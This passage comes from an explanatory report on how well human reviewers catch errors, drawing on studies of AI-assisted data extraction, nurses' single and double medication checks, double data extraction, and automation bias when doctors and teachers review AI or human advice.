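The AI-assisted arm also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues had difficulty tracking time consistently. The difference in major errors could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap (2.2% to 2.8% and 2.4% to 3.1%). For an organisation choosing between the two methods, these results favour AI assistance, which was faster and at least as accurate.

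The 9.0% is the share of elements that were still wrong after the check. We can't conclude from it that the verifiers were good at catching the AI's mistakes, because it also depends on how many elements were wrong before. Assuming the verifiers introduced no errors of their own, they caught only a tenth of the errors if the models got 10% of the elements wrong, half if the models got 18% wrong, and 70% if the models got 30% wrong.

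To measure the detection rate, researchers must score the AI's answers before anyone checks them and then see which errors the verifier removes. Many tests only score the unchecked answers, which gives only the draft error rate. For instance, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to extract 48 items from each of eight studies on knee surgery and compared the output with a gold standard.

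The 9.0% includes missing items, which were the most common error in both arms, so the share of elements with a wrong number must be smaller. Deciding what counted as an error also involved judgment. The two arms gave different answers for 22.8% of the elements, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so for at least 2.8% of the elements the answers differed and neither counted as wrong. For example, two extractors might describe the same treatment in different amounts of detail.

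The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3.0 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now well out of date. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, but the final error rate may not fall in proportion, because the errors that disappear may be the obvious ones the verifier would have caught anyway.

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a study protocol posted in June, describes a planned successor study that compares two teams working on the same 100 clinical trials. In one team, a person prompts Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, to extract the data, and a second person verifies it. In the other, one person extracts the data and another verifies it. The main comparison covers 4,400 data elements. A senior researcher who does not know which team produced which answers settles every disagreement.

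The researchers also plan to keep Claude's answers from before the human check, which are missing from the results of Gartlehner and colleagues. But they plan to examine those answers only for elements on which the two finished tables disagree. Suppose Claude gets a dose wrong, its verifier corrects it, and the other team also has the right dose. The finished tables agree, so the researchers won't examine the correction. An error that both teams share would go unnoticed for the same reason. Measuring the detection rate would require comparing Claude's original answers with the correct ones for every element, or at least for a random sample.

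### Why the rates differ

The difference is partly due to whether reviewers can consult a source. BMJ reviewers had only the manuscript, which could show them that a trial had assigned its patients badly, but not necessarily that an author had miscopied a plausible number from the laboratory records. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* had the source table, usually only a few rows long, on the same screen. They caught 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, which is the best available estimate for misattributed numbers, but few real reviewers have such an easy task. Someone checking a paper by an AI research agent has to work out which of many result files a number should have come from before comparing the two.

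The data-entry experiments show that people miss errors even with the source in front of them. A person comparing a sheet of paper with a screen can skip a line, or glance at a number and see what she expects. Retyping the numbers makes that much harder, because she has to read every value on the paper and the computer does the comparing. Reading aloud also makes the two people go through the values one at a time. In visual checking, which is how most people check an AI draft, the reviewer decides how closely to look at each value.

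The kind of error affects how many reviewers catch, most clearly within a single experiment, where the reviewers and conditions stay the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, reviewers caught 82% of garbled numbers but 31% of figures that broke the rules. A garbled number matches nothing in the table, while a figure that breaks the rules may match it perfectly and still be the wrong kind of figure. The overall rate of about 67% therefore depends partly on the mix of errors. With two errors of each kind, the same reviewers would have caught about 57%.

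Reviewers can also look directly at a simple error and miss it. In Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet, one formula compared spending with a limit of 7,000, but the instructions on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected the formula, although nearly all of them looked at it twice. Those who corrected it spent 14 seconds on the first visit and 12 on the second, and the others spent only slightly less. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they did not examine the number in it. Among the students, 58% corrected it, but with only 13 professionals, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

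Expertise helps most when finding the error takes judgment. The professionals outperformed the students by 16 percentage points on formulas and 20 on company rules, but by only 5 on data entry. They also took less time, averaging 28 minutes against the students' 36. An earlier experiment by Galletta and colleagues found no advantage for experts on formula errors, which Bishop and McDaid think may be because participants in that experiment rated their own expertise. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* needed no special knowledge to spot a number from the wrong year, but many evidently needed more than a short tutorial to apply the rules on emissions. An accountant who specialises in emissions would presumably have accepted BlackBerry's figure and rejected more of the rule-breaking ones, but might be no better than anyone else at noticing two swapped digits.

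Reviewers who spend more time generally catch more errors, though the evidence is not clear-cut. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells each participant selected and for how long. The number of cells inspected accounted for 64% of the variation in errors corrected. Some of this is built into the measure, because they counted every edited cell as inspected, and correcting an error means editing a cell. More diligent people may also be better at the task. In *Bias in the Loop*, time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated before adjustment. After adjusting for attitudes and personal characteristics, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants caught more errors and were more accurate, but also raised more false alarms.

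Software engineers have long limited how fast this kind of work is done. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) recommends that one person inspect no more than about 100 lines of code an hour, because faster inspection finds fewer errors. It also recommends stopping after about an hour, because attention declines. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* took 48 seconds per figure once they had settled in, or 75 figures an hour, with the source table already open. At that pace, a reviewer would need more than 13 hours to check a draft with 1,000 values, and she would still miss about a third of the errors if she did no better than those participants.

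## How much does a second reviewer add?

If one reviewer misses a third of the errors in a draft, an organisation may well ask a second person to check it. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors.

If two reviewers each miss a share m of the errors, and the second is no more likely to miss an error that the first missed than any other error, then a share m² will get past both. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of the errors would together catch 1 − 0.3², or 91%, and a third would raise this to 97%. In a draft with 20 errors, one such reviewer would leave 6 and two would leave about 2.

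An error that one reviewer misses is more likely to be a hard one, so the second reviewer is more likely to miss it too. Suppose both reviewers catch 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, and a draft contains equal numbers of each. Each reviewer misses 40% of the errors, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 16%. But both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. In general, the share that both miss is m² plus the variance of the miss rate across errors, where m is the average miss rate. Here that is 0.16 + 0.09. If some errors were obvious and the rest undetectable, a second reviewer would add nothing.

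Something in the surroundings can also mislead both people in the same way. In *Independent Double Checks* (2019), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American drug-safety organisation, distinguishes an individual's own slips, such as miscalculating a dose, from errors that the surroundings make more likely, such as misreading a badly designed label. A second person will rarely repeat the first person's miscalculation but may well misread the same label.

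The rule can hold fairly well when people search separately. The three scientists who each searched the same 100 trial reports for discrepancies found 46% of them on average. Two of them together would have found 72% on average, close to the 71% that the rule predicts. The match looks a little better than it is because the total leaves out discrepancies that nobody found. But each scientist started from the reports rather than a colleague's list, which is unusual for a second review.

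### What 82 nurses caught alone and in pairs

The most direct test of the rule comes from hospitals. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a randomised trial that Westbrook's research group at Macquarie University in Sydney published in March. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations, two at a time. They handled 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect an error the researchers had planted.

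During its session, each pair of nurses used a single check, by one nurse alone, for some sets of medicines and an independent double check for others. In the double check, each nurse separately went through the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medicines.

Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors (95% confidence interval 60.9% to 71.4%), and pairs caught 77.7% (72.9% to 81.9%). After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that pairs caught 11% more errors in relative terms (confidence interval 1% to 21%). The double check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

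If the two nurses' misses had been independent, pairs would have caught 1 − 0.337², or 88.6%. The second nurse therefore delivered about half of the improvement that the rule predicts. The average also hides a large difference between newer and more experienced nurses:

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Prediction if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
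| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Only the experienced nurses caught more errors with a double check than alone. The share they caught with a double check was within 4 percentage points of the prediction, a gap that could be due to chance. The newer nurses' share fell from 73% alone to 67% with a double check, which could also be due to chance. They did better alone than the experienced nurses, so they had less room to improve, but that hardly explains why a second check added nothing. The rule gives only an approximate prediction for each group, because a newer nurse may have had an experienced partner.

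### Less effort in company

Part of the shortfall presumably comes from planted errors that were hard for everyone. Another part may come from social loafing, if each nurse made less effort because a colleague was checking too. To look for this, the researchers compared nurses' detection rates when they checked alone and when they checked first in a pair. The newer nurses' rate was 26% higher alone. Since they caught 73% of the errors alone, they must have caught about 58% as first checkers.

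Westbrook writes that nurses overall were 10% less likely to detect errors "when working in pairs than when checking alone". This makes sense as a statement about each nurse's own detection rate, since pairs together caught more errors than single nurses did. A 10% fall would take that rate from 66% to about 60%, and two independent checkers at 60% would catch 84%. On this reading, reduced effort accounts for about 5 of the 11 points between the predicted 88.6% and the actual 77.7%. Shared difficulty would account for the other 6, unless the second nurse reduced their effort more than the first.

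The newer nurses' results suggest that second checkers may have put in less effort. If the first checker caught 58% of errors and the pair caught 67%, the second nurse found only about a fifth of the errors the first had missed. Those errors were probably harder than average, but nurses who caught 73% alone should have found more of them. The calculation is rough because it mixes adjusted and unadjusted figures. Another possible reason is that a junior nurse working beside a senior colleague may notice a problem but hesitate to mention it.

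If misses were otherwise independent, loafing would have to cut each person's detection rate from 66% to 42% before a pair did no better than one person alone. Yet McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, and pairs did not detect errors better than individuals in any of them. Four were psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search, the tasks in this literature that most resemble reading a draft. The benefit may have disappeared because both people found the same errors hard to spot and each made less effort, or the studies may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

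### Was the second check really independent?

Safety organisations have long quoted a much higher detection rate than 77.7%. Pharmacy Times (2003) reported that a check misses about 5% of errors, citing studies with errors planted in simulated pharmacy orders. In 2019 ISMP still wrote that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%.

That 95% comes from two pharmacy studies, published in 1998 and 2001, in which a second person checked for mistakes in orders that somebody else had filled or that researchers had altered. An AI that writes a draft is like the person who fills the order, so the "double check" in these studies corresponds to review by one person, and the studies don't measure what a second reviewer adds. ISMP's list of studies also includes much lower rates, such as 58% for a second person checking drugs during anaesthesia.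 At the rates in the 2026 trial, an error rate of 10% would fall to 3.4% after a single check and to 2.2% after an independent double check.

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) compared one check with two. The researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to give a simulated patient either insulin, for which hospital policy required a double check, or the sedative midazolam, for which it did not. They planted a wrong vial and a wrong dose in both scenarios. With a single check, 54% noticed the wrong vial and 9% noticed the wrong dose. With a double check, those figures rose to 100% and 33%.

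These gains are larger than the rule predicts for two independent checks, which should have raised detection from 54% to 79% for one error and from 9% to 17% for the other. Something besides the second check probably helped, most likely the drug, since nurses may take more care with insulin anyway. The samples were also small. With a double check, 7 of 21 pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with 2 of 22 without one. Independent double checks caught both errors more often than primed ones.

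Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest why so many nurses missed the wrong dose. The nurses could identify the wrong vial by comparing it with the order, but they had to use their own knowledge to question a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. People may find it hard to switch from mechanical comparison to critical thinking. The experiment also showed a weakness in the arithmetic, which assumes that an error is caught once either person notices it. In some cases, a more experienced nurse talked a less experienced one out of acting on a suspicion.

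In a smaller simulation at a British children's hospital, 21 nurses detected 49 of 76 planted problems (64%) alone and 37 of 42 (88%) in pairs. The rule predicts 87% for pairs if the two nurses detect problems independently. With so few cases, though, the true rate for pairs could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%.

The 1% figure in the first section comes from a study by Westbrook's group, who observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a Sydney children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and explained step by step how to do one. The nurses carried out 3,296 primed checks and only 36 independent ones, so the researchers had to analyse the two kinds together. They counted 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others. This is good evidence that primed checks, as nurses usually perform them, achieve little, but it provides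 almost no evidence about independent checks.

The result was different for drugs that did not require a double check. Nurses asked for one anyway for 416 of 1,577 doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, although only seven of the checks were independent. Perhaps a check that a nurse asks for gets more attention than a compulsory one. But nurses chose which doses to have checked, and those doses may already have been safer in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed.

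People sometimes skip most of a double check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation of giving opioids, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. The most common was checking the dose, which 48% did.

Checking independently does seem to help when people manage it. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who collaborated. Participants also did better when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it, which fits Pfeiffer and colleagues' explanation of the missed dose.

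### Extracting the same data twice

In one procedure for compiling medical evidence, two people fill in the same table from the same papers without seeing each other's answers, then compare their entries. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, tested how much the comparison improves the data. Their 100 participants extracted side-effect figures from ten trials of drugs or ten trials of other treatments, then switched to the other kind before a cross-check.

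After the cross-check, the error rate fell by about a third, from 64.65% to 44.88% for drug trials and from 59.90% to 39.54% for the others. These rates are high partly because they count whole trials, which can each contain several values, but the results for individual table cells showed a similar pattern.

If errors were independent, two people would both get the same trial wrong 42% of the time for drugs and 36% for other treatments, only a few points below the final error rates. The cross-check could still have corrected more errors, because two people can be wrong about different values in the same trial, and a careful comparison would then correct both. For many of the remaining errors, the two people probably either made the same mistake, perhaps because the paper reported side effects confusingly, or settled a disagreement the wrong way. Tang and colleagues suggest that researchers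 consider a third extraction. If that removed another third of the errors, between 26% and 30% of the trials would still be wrong.

*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a 2017 review, describes an older experiment on 30 trials. Buscemi and colleagues compared double extraction with having someone verify an existing table, as people now do with AI output. Two independent extractors made significantly fewer errors than one extractor with a verifier, a difference of 21.7%, but took 49 minutes longer on average. The reference answers came from one person's extraction that a statistician had verified, which should, if anything, have favoured verification, so the advantage of independent extraction is probably real.

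The choice of method had little effect on the conclusions, however. In six meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, the combined estimates hardly differed. *Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews* (2025) still recommends at least two independent extractors, although this nearly doubles the time.

### Should hospitals keep mandatory double checks?

In a 2019 systematic review of 13 hospital studies, Westbrook and four colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce drug errors. Most of the studies did not specify exactly what the second person had to do, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks. The reviewers rated just three of the studies as good. One of these measured only whether nurses followed the rules, one was the experiment by Douglass and colleagues, and the third was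 an observational study in Finland, in which double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error. The reviewers described the Finnish checks as independent, but the same group later wrote that the study did not define double-checking.

ISMP replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that all seven studies that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double checks. The reviewers had asked which results were statistically significant and well founded, while ISMP looked at the direction of the results. Counting how many studies favor double checks is reasonable when the studies are small, but it does not help if they share a bias. In one of the seven, a trial with insulin, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records for errors by nurses who checked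 alone. That difference would make double checks look better even if they prevented no errors.

ISMP opposes requiring double checks for all high-risk drugs or all children. It recommends barcode scanning to confirm the patient, drug and dose, and would keep independent double checks for a few tasks where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as setting an infusion pump. With fewer checks, nurses would have more time to do each one properly. Few studies have tested this kind of selective checking, so the poor results of blanket policies are only weak evidence against it.

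Westbrook argues that hospitals should strengthen single checks and let nurses decide when they need a colleague. Double checks interrupt other work and can delay urgent drugs. The Sydney study originally estimated that they took about 133 nursing hours a day in one hospital. Westbrook's 2026 article assumes more doses a day and estimates about 300 hours. A children's intensive-care unit in the United States stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs and monitored 4,417 patients over 40 months. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase.

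The American result is directly relevant to ISMP's case because it concerns the drugs for which ISMP most wants to keep the check, but 4,417 patients are too few to rule out a rare catastrophe. Even if none of those patients had suffered one, the true risk could be as high as about 1 in 1,500.

The two sides agree that primed checks on long lists of drugs are a poor use of time, but disagree about whether hospitals can achieve independent checks on a short list. Written policy alone does not seem to be enough. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts and found that 63% required the check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do a double check or why independence matters. One medication safety officer thought that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" instead of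 "what is this?". In the 2026 trial, nurses overwhelmingly said that independent double checks were not feasible on a busy ward. A shorter list might make them feasible, but nobody has shown this.

Halligan and colleagues note that double checks also help prevent theft of controlled drugs and that nurses find them reassuring, so a hospital might keep some of these checks even if they caught no errors.

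Researchers are now trying out single checks. Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* announces a $5 million programme, led by Westbrook, to replace double checks with stronger single checks in ten hospitals. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned 12-month feasibility study in six hospital services in England. Single checks will be the default, and oncology wards, which have their own procedures, will not take part. Newly qualified and agency nurses may choose a "supported" single check, in which they prepare and check the drug themselves but ask a colleague about one specific point, such as a difficult calculation. The study has no randomised comparison group, so it will show more about whether wards can make the change than about whether the change is safe.

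### Two readers of one AI draft

None of these experiments involved an AI draft, so their percentages are only a rough guide to what a second reader would add. The main difference is what the second person sees. A second nurse compares a physical object with a written order, has only a few things to compare, and can read the label and the patient's wristband directly, whatever a colleague has said about them. Two readers of an AI draft start from the same sentence, so both checks depend on the draft even if the readers work independently of each other.

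Two analysts who searched Gap's announcement for Bing's misattributed 37.4% could both have found the number and accepted it. Like the badly designed drug label, a misattributed number can lead reviewers who check it the same way to make the same mistake.

A second reader should help more with lapses of attention than with misunderstood rules, because two people are less likely to share a lapse. If misses were independent, pairing the participants who checked emissions figures would raise their detection rate from 82% to 97% for garbled numbers, and from 31% to 52% for figures that broke the rules. The 97% is fairly believable, but the 52% is probably too high, because a second person given the same short tutorial would often misunderstand the same rules.

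Adding a second reader also takes more time than adding a second nurse, which takes a few more minutes for each set of medicines. At the pace of those participants, a second reading of a draft with 1,000 values would take another 13 hours. If 20 of the values were wrong and the second reader added as much as the second nurse did in the 2026 trial, the second reader would catch about two more errors. That may be worthwhile for a table of drug doses, but not for most business reports.

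Double extraction suggests that the second reviewer could do more good by checking the values that would cause the most harm if wrong than by rereading the whole draft. Finding each value in the source before looking at the draft restores some of the independence that both reviewers lose when they start from the AI's text. A short list keeps the work manageable, as in ISMP's proposal for high-risk drugs. When the new value and the draft disagree, the two reviewers should return to the source together, so that the more senior person's opinion does not settle the matter.

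## Do people check AI drafts less carefully than human ones?

People sometimes check AI drafts less carefully than human ones, but knowing that a machine wrote the draft seems to matter less than having a draft at all. Few experiments can separate these two effects. Most show only that people do worse when an AI gives them a wrong answer than when it gives them a right one, and a wrong answer from a colleague might do just as much harm.

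### From the cockpit to the AI draft

Research on automation bias grew out of aviation, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring of aircraft. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated plane. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

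The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. A reviewer of an AI draft may make similar mistakes by overlooking a fact the draft leaves out or accepting a wrong value it contains.

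Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid that is usually right can improve the overall result while making people worse at catching its errors. This is a problem for error review, where the reviewer's whole job is to catch those errors.

The joystick probably contributed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that people become complacent about automation when they also have manual tasks competing for their attention. A doctor who approves AI-drafted notes between patients is in much the same position as the students, but an analyst with a free afternoon and one report to check may be less prone to the bias.

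### Not looking, or looking and deferring

A reviewer who accepts Bing's 5.9% margin for Gap may never have opened the company's announcement, or she may have opened it, seen 3.9%, and assumed that Bing was using a better definition. She misses the error in both cases, but making the announcement easier to reach would help only in the first.

To find out which of these was happening in the simulator, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine the pilot should turn off, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On average, they showed no preference for the computer. They chose whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. A similar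 scenario about a car, with 69 students, gave the same average result.

Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges, because students in the aircraft scenario, who were shown both readings, did not on average favour the computer's. The inference is reasonable but indirect. Nobody recorded where the simulator students were looking, and students in the scenario were told exactly how reliable each source was, which a reviewer rarely knows. They also differed from one another, with some leaning towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

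In another of Skitka's simulator experiments, with 144 students, telling participants that they must verify every instruction from the aid made no significant difference. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or adding a second crew member. Explaining the two kinds of mistake beforehand helped a little. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

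Eye-tracking shows more directly how carefully people check. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, which are the closest equivalent to omissions in a draft, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also looked less often and for less time at cancers the AI had not marked. This fits Skitka's explanation, although they may also have looked only briefly because they did not recognise the cancer.

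Most research on language models cannot show whether people who used a wrong answer had checked it, because it records only that they used it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. All 18 studies in the paper's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification.

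### Doctors given wrong advice

In the best-known recent experiment on automation bias, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard system for describing findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

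| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience evidently helped, but even this group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

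The left-hand column of the table shows the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice. No group worked without advice, so the table doesn't show how far bad advice lowered their accuracy from its normal level. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right by themselves, for example, then good advice raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and bad advice lowered it by 40. The split would be different if their accuracy without advice were higher or lower than 60%.

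The experiment also tests how people use advice on a judgement, rather than how they check a written fact. The radiologist has no document that gives the correct category, so if she hesitates between two neighbouring ones, it is sensible to follow a system that has been right every time so far. An analyst who doubts Bing's figure for Gap's operating margin can look it up instead of weighing that figure against her own judgement. The radiologists' results are more relevant to a reviewer who judges a draft on plausibility, because she too has only her own impression to compare with the machine's output.

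Advice from language models can mislead doctors as well. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups and gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources, but one group's recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

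Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice with planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. For first-choice diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. If both groups did equally well on the error-free cases, the second group named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. The wrong advice lowered scores, but the physicians often resisted it or never saw it. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

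The trial had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez points out, it shows that training did not prevent the harm, but not that training was useless. This limitation matters more than the age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, which matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They may have become better at weighing the AI's advice in general, or only learned from the light which recommendations to doubt.

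Neither trial had a group that received the same wrong advice from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment that made this comparison. Physicians received incorrect advice and were told either that it came from an AI or that it came from a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

### Changing only the name on the draft

To isolate the effect of believing that an AI wrote a draft, researchers have to show all reviewers the same text with the same errors and randomly vary whether they are told a person or an AI wrote it. Comparing how many errors reviewers catch in real AI and human drafts isn't enough, because the drafts would also differ in other ways. People's number errors are often easier to spot than a language model's, so reviewers could check both equally carefully and still catch fewer of the AI's.

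Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in her own subject with a mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grader. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

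| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average remaining error, human label | Average remaining error, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label (confidence interval about 8% to 36%), after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. Without those adjustments, the difference was only about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. On its own, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but in a combined analysis the effect of the AI label differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

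The teachers' task was closer to error review than the mammography experiment was, because the evidence was on the screen and they only had to count the correct answers. That also made it unusually easy. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that vaguer evidence, time pressure or fatigue might increase deference to an AI or make teachers rely more on their own judgement. It is also unclear how harshness applies to a written report, since a sales forecast can be too cautious or too optimistic but a wrong date is simply an error.

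Their explanation is less convincing than the result itself. They propose that a harsh mark makes an AI seem competent, and calculate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares come from separate analyses and total more than 100%, so they must overlap. Teachers also rated ability and responsibility after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. Elsewhere in the paper, teachers rated the human grader's ability above the AI's for both harsh and lenient marks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more able.

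The teachers' general doubts about AI did not protect them from the label's effect. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. An organisation that assigns AI drafts to its most technically confident staff may therefore not be choosing the reviewers who are hardest to mislead. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with less favourable attitudes to AI caught more errors.

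In another labelling experiment, which used longer pieces of prose, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*). The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and it made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert. Hedrih (2026) notes in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that most participants believed the label, so disbelief does not explain the result. But a message can persuade people without containing any wrong values, and the researchers did not ask participants to look for errors.

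### When people trust AI too little

People can also reject good work because AI helped produce it. *Study* (Moone, 2026) describes two experiments with experienced auditors from large firms in the Netherlands. Before working through an audit case, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. Those who wrote about a weakness discounted good AI-supported advice much more heavily. The researchers think that a firm's emphasis on AI makes auditors with few AI skills feel inadequate, and that these auditors dismiss the advice to defend themselves.

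Because the advice was good, the experiments show that distrust can do harm but not whether it can also help. In error review, the same defensiveness would lead reviewers to flag more correct values as wrong, and it might also help them catch more errors. Measuring both effects would require a draft containing both correct and incorrect values.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that showing AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, which is like assuming that two reviewers of the same draft will miss different errors.

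Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One suggestion is that the physicians with access gained so little because they dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this.

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

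People can trust AI too little and still be misled by it. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a radiologist working alone is right in 70. If she sides with the AI in only half of their disagreements, she rejects many of its correct answers but also accepts some wrong ones that she would have avoided by herself. Researchers who look at her average performance will find that she undervalues the AI, but they will find automation bias if they look only at the cases the AI got wrong.

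People who see an AI make mistakes may trust it less than they should. Students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid's instructions were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%. The researchers had warned them that the aid was fallible, so its visible errors may not fully explain the low estimate. The students still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, which could mean that distrust made them check, or that they learned how often it was wrong by checking.

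### Does fluent prose hide errors?

A common worry is that reviewers check language models' drafts less carefully because the sentences are confident and well written. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Blanchard and colleagues observe that correct and incorrect answers can be equally fluent, and report that adding an explanation can make people rely more on both. This finding is probably the closest evidence available, but people may be convinced by the reasons in an explanation rather than by its polished prose.

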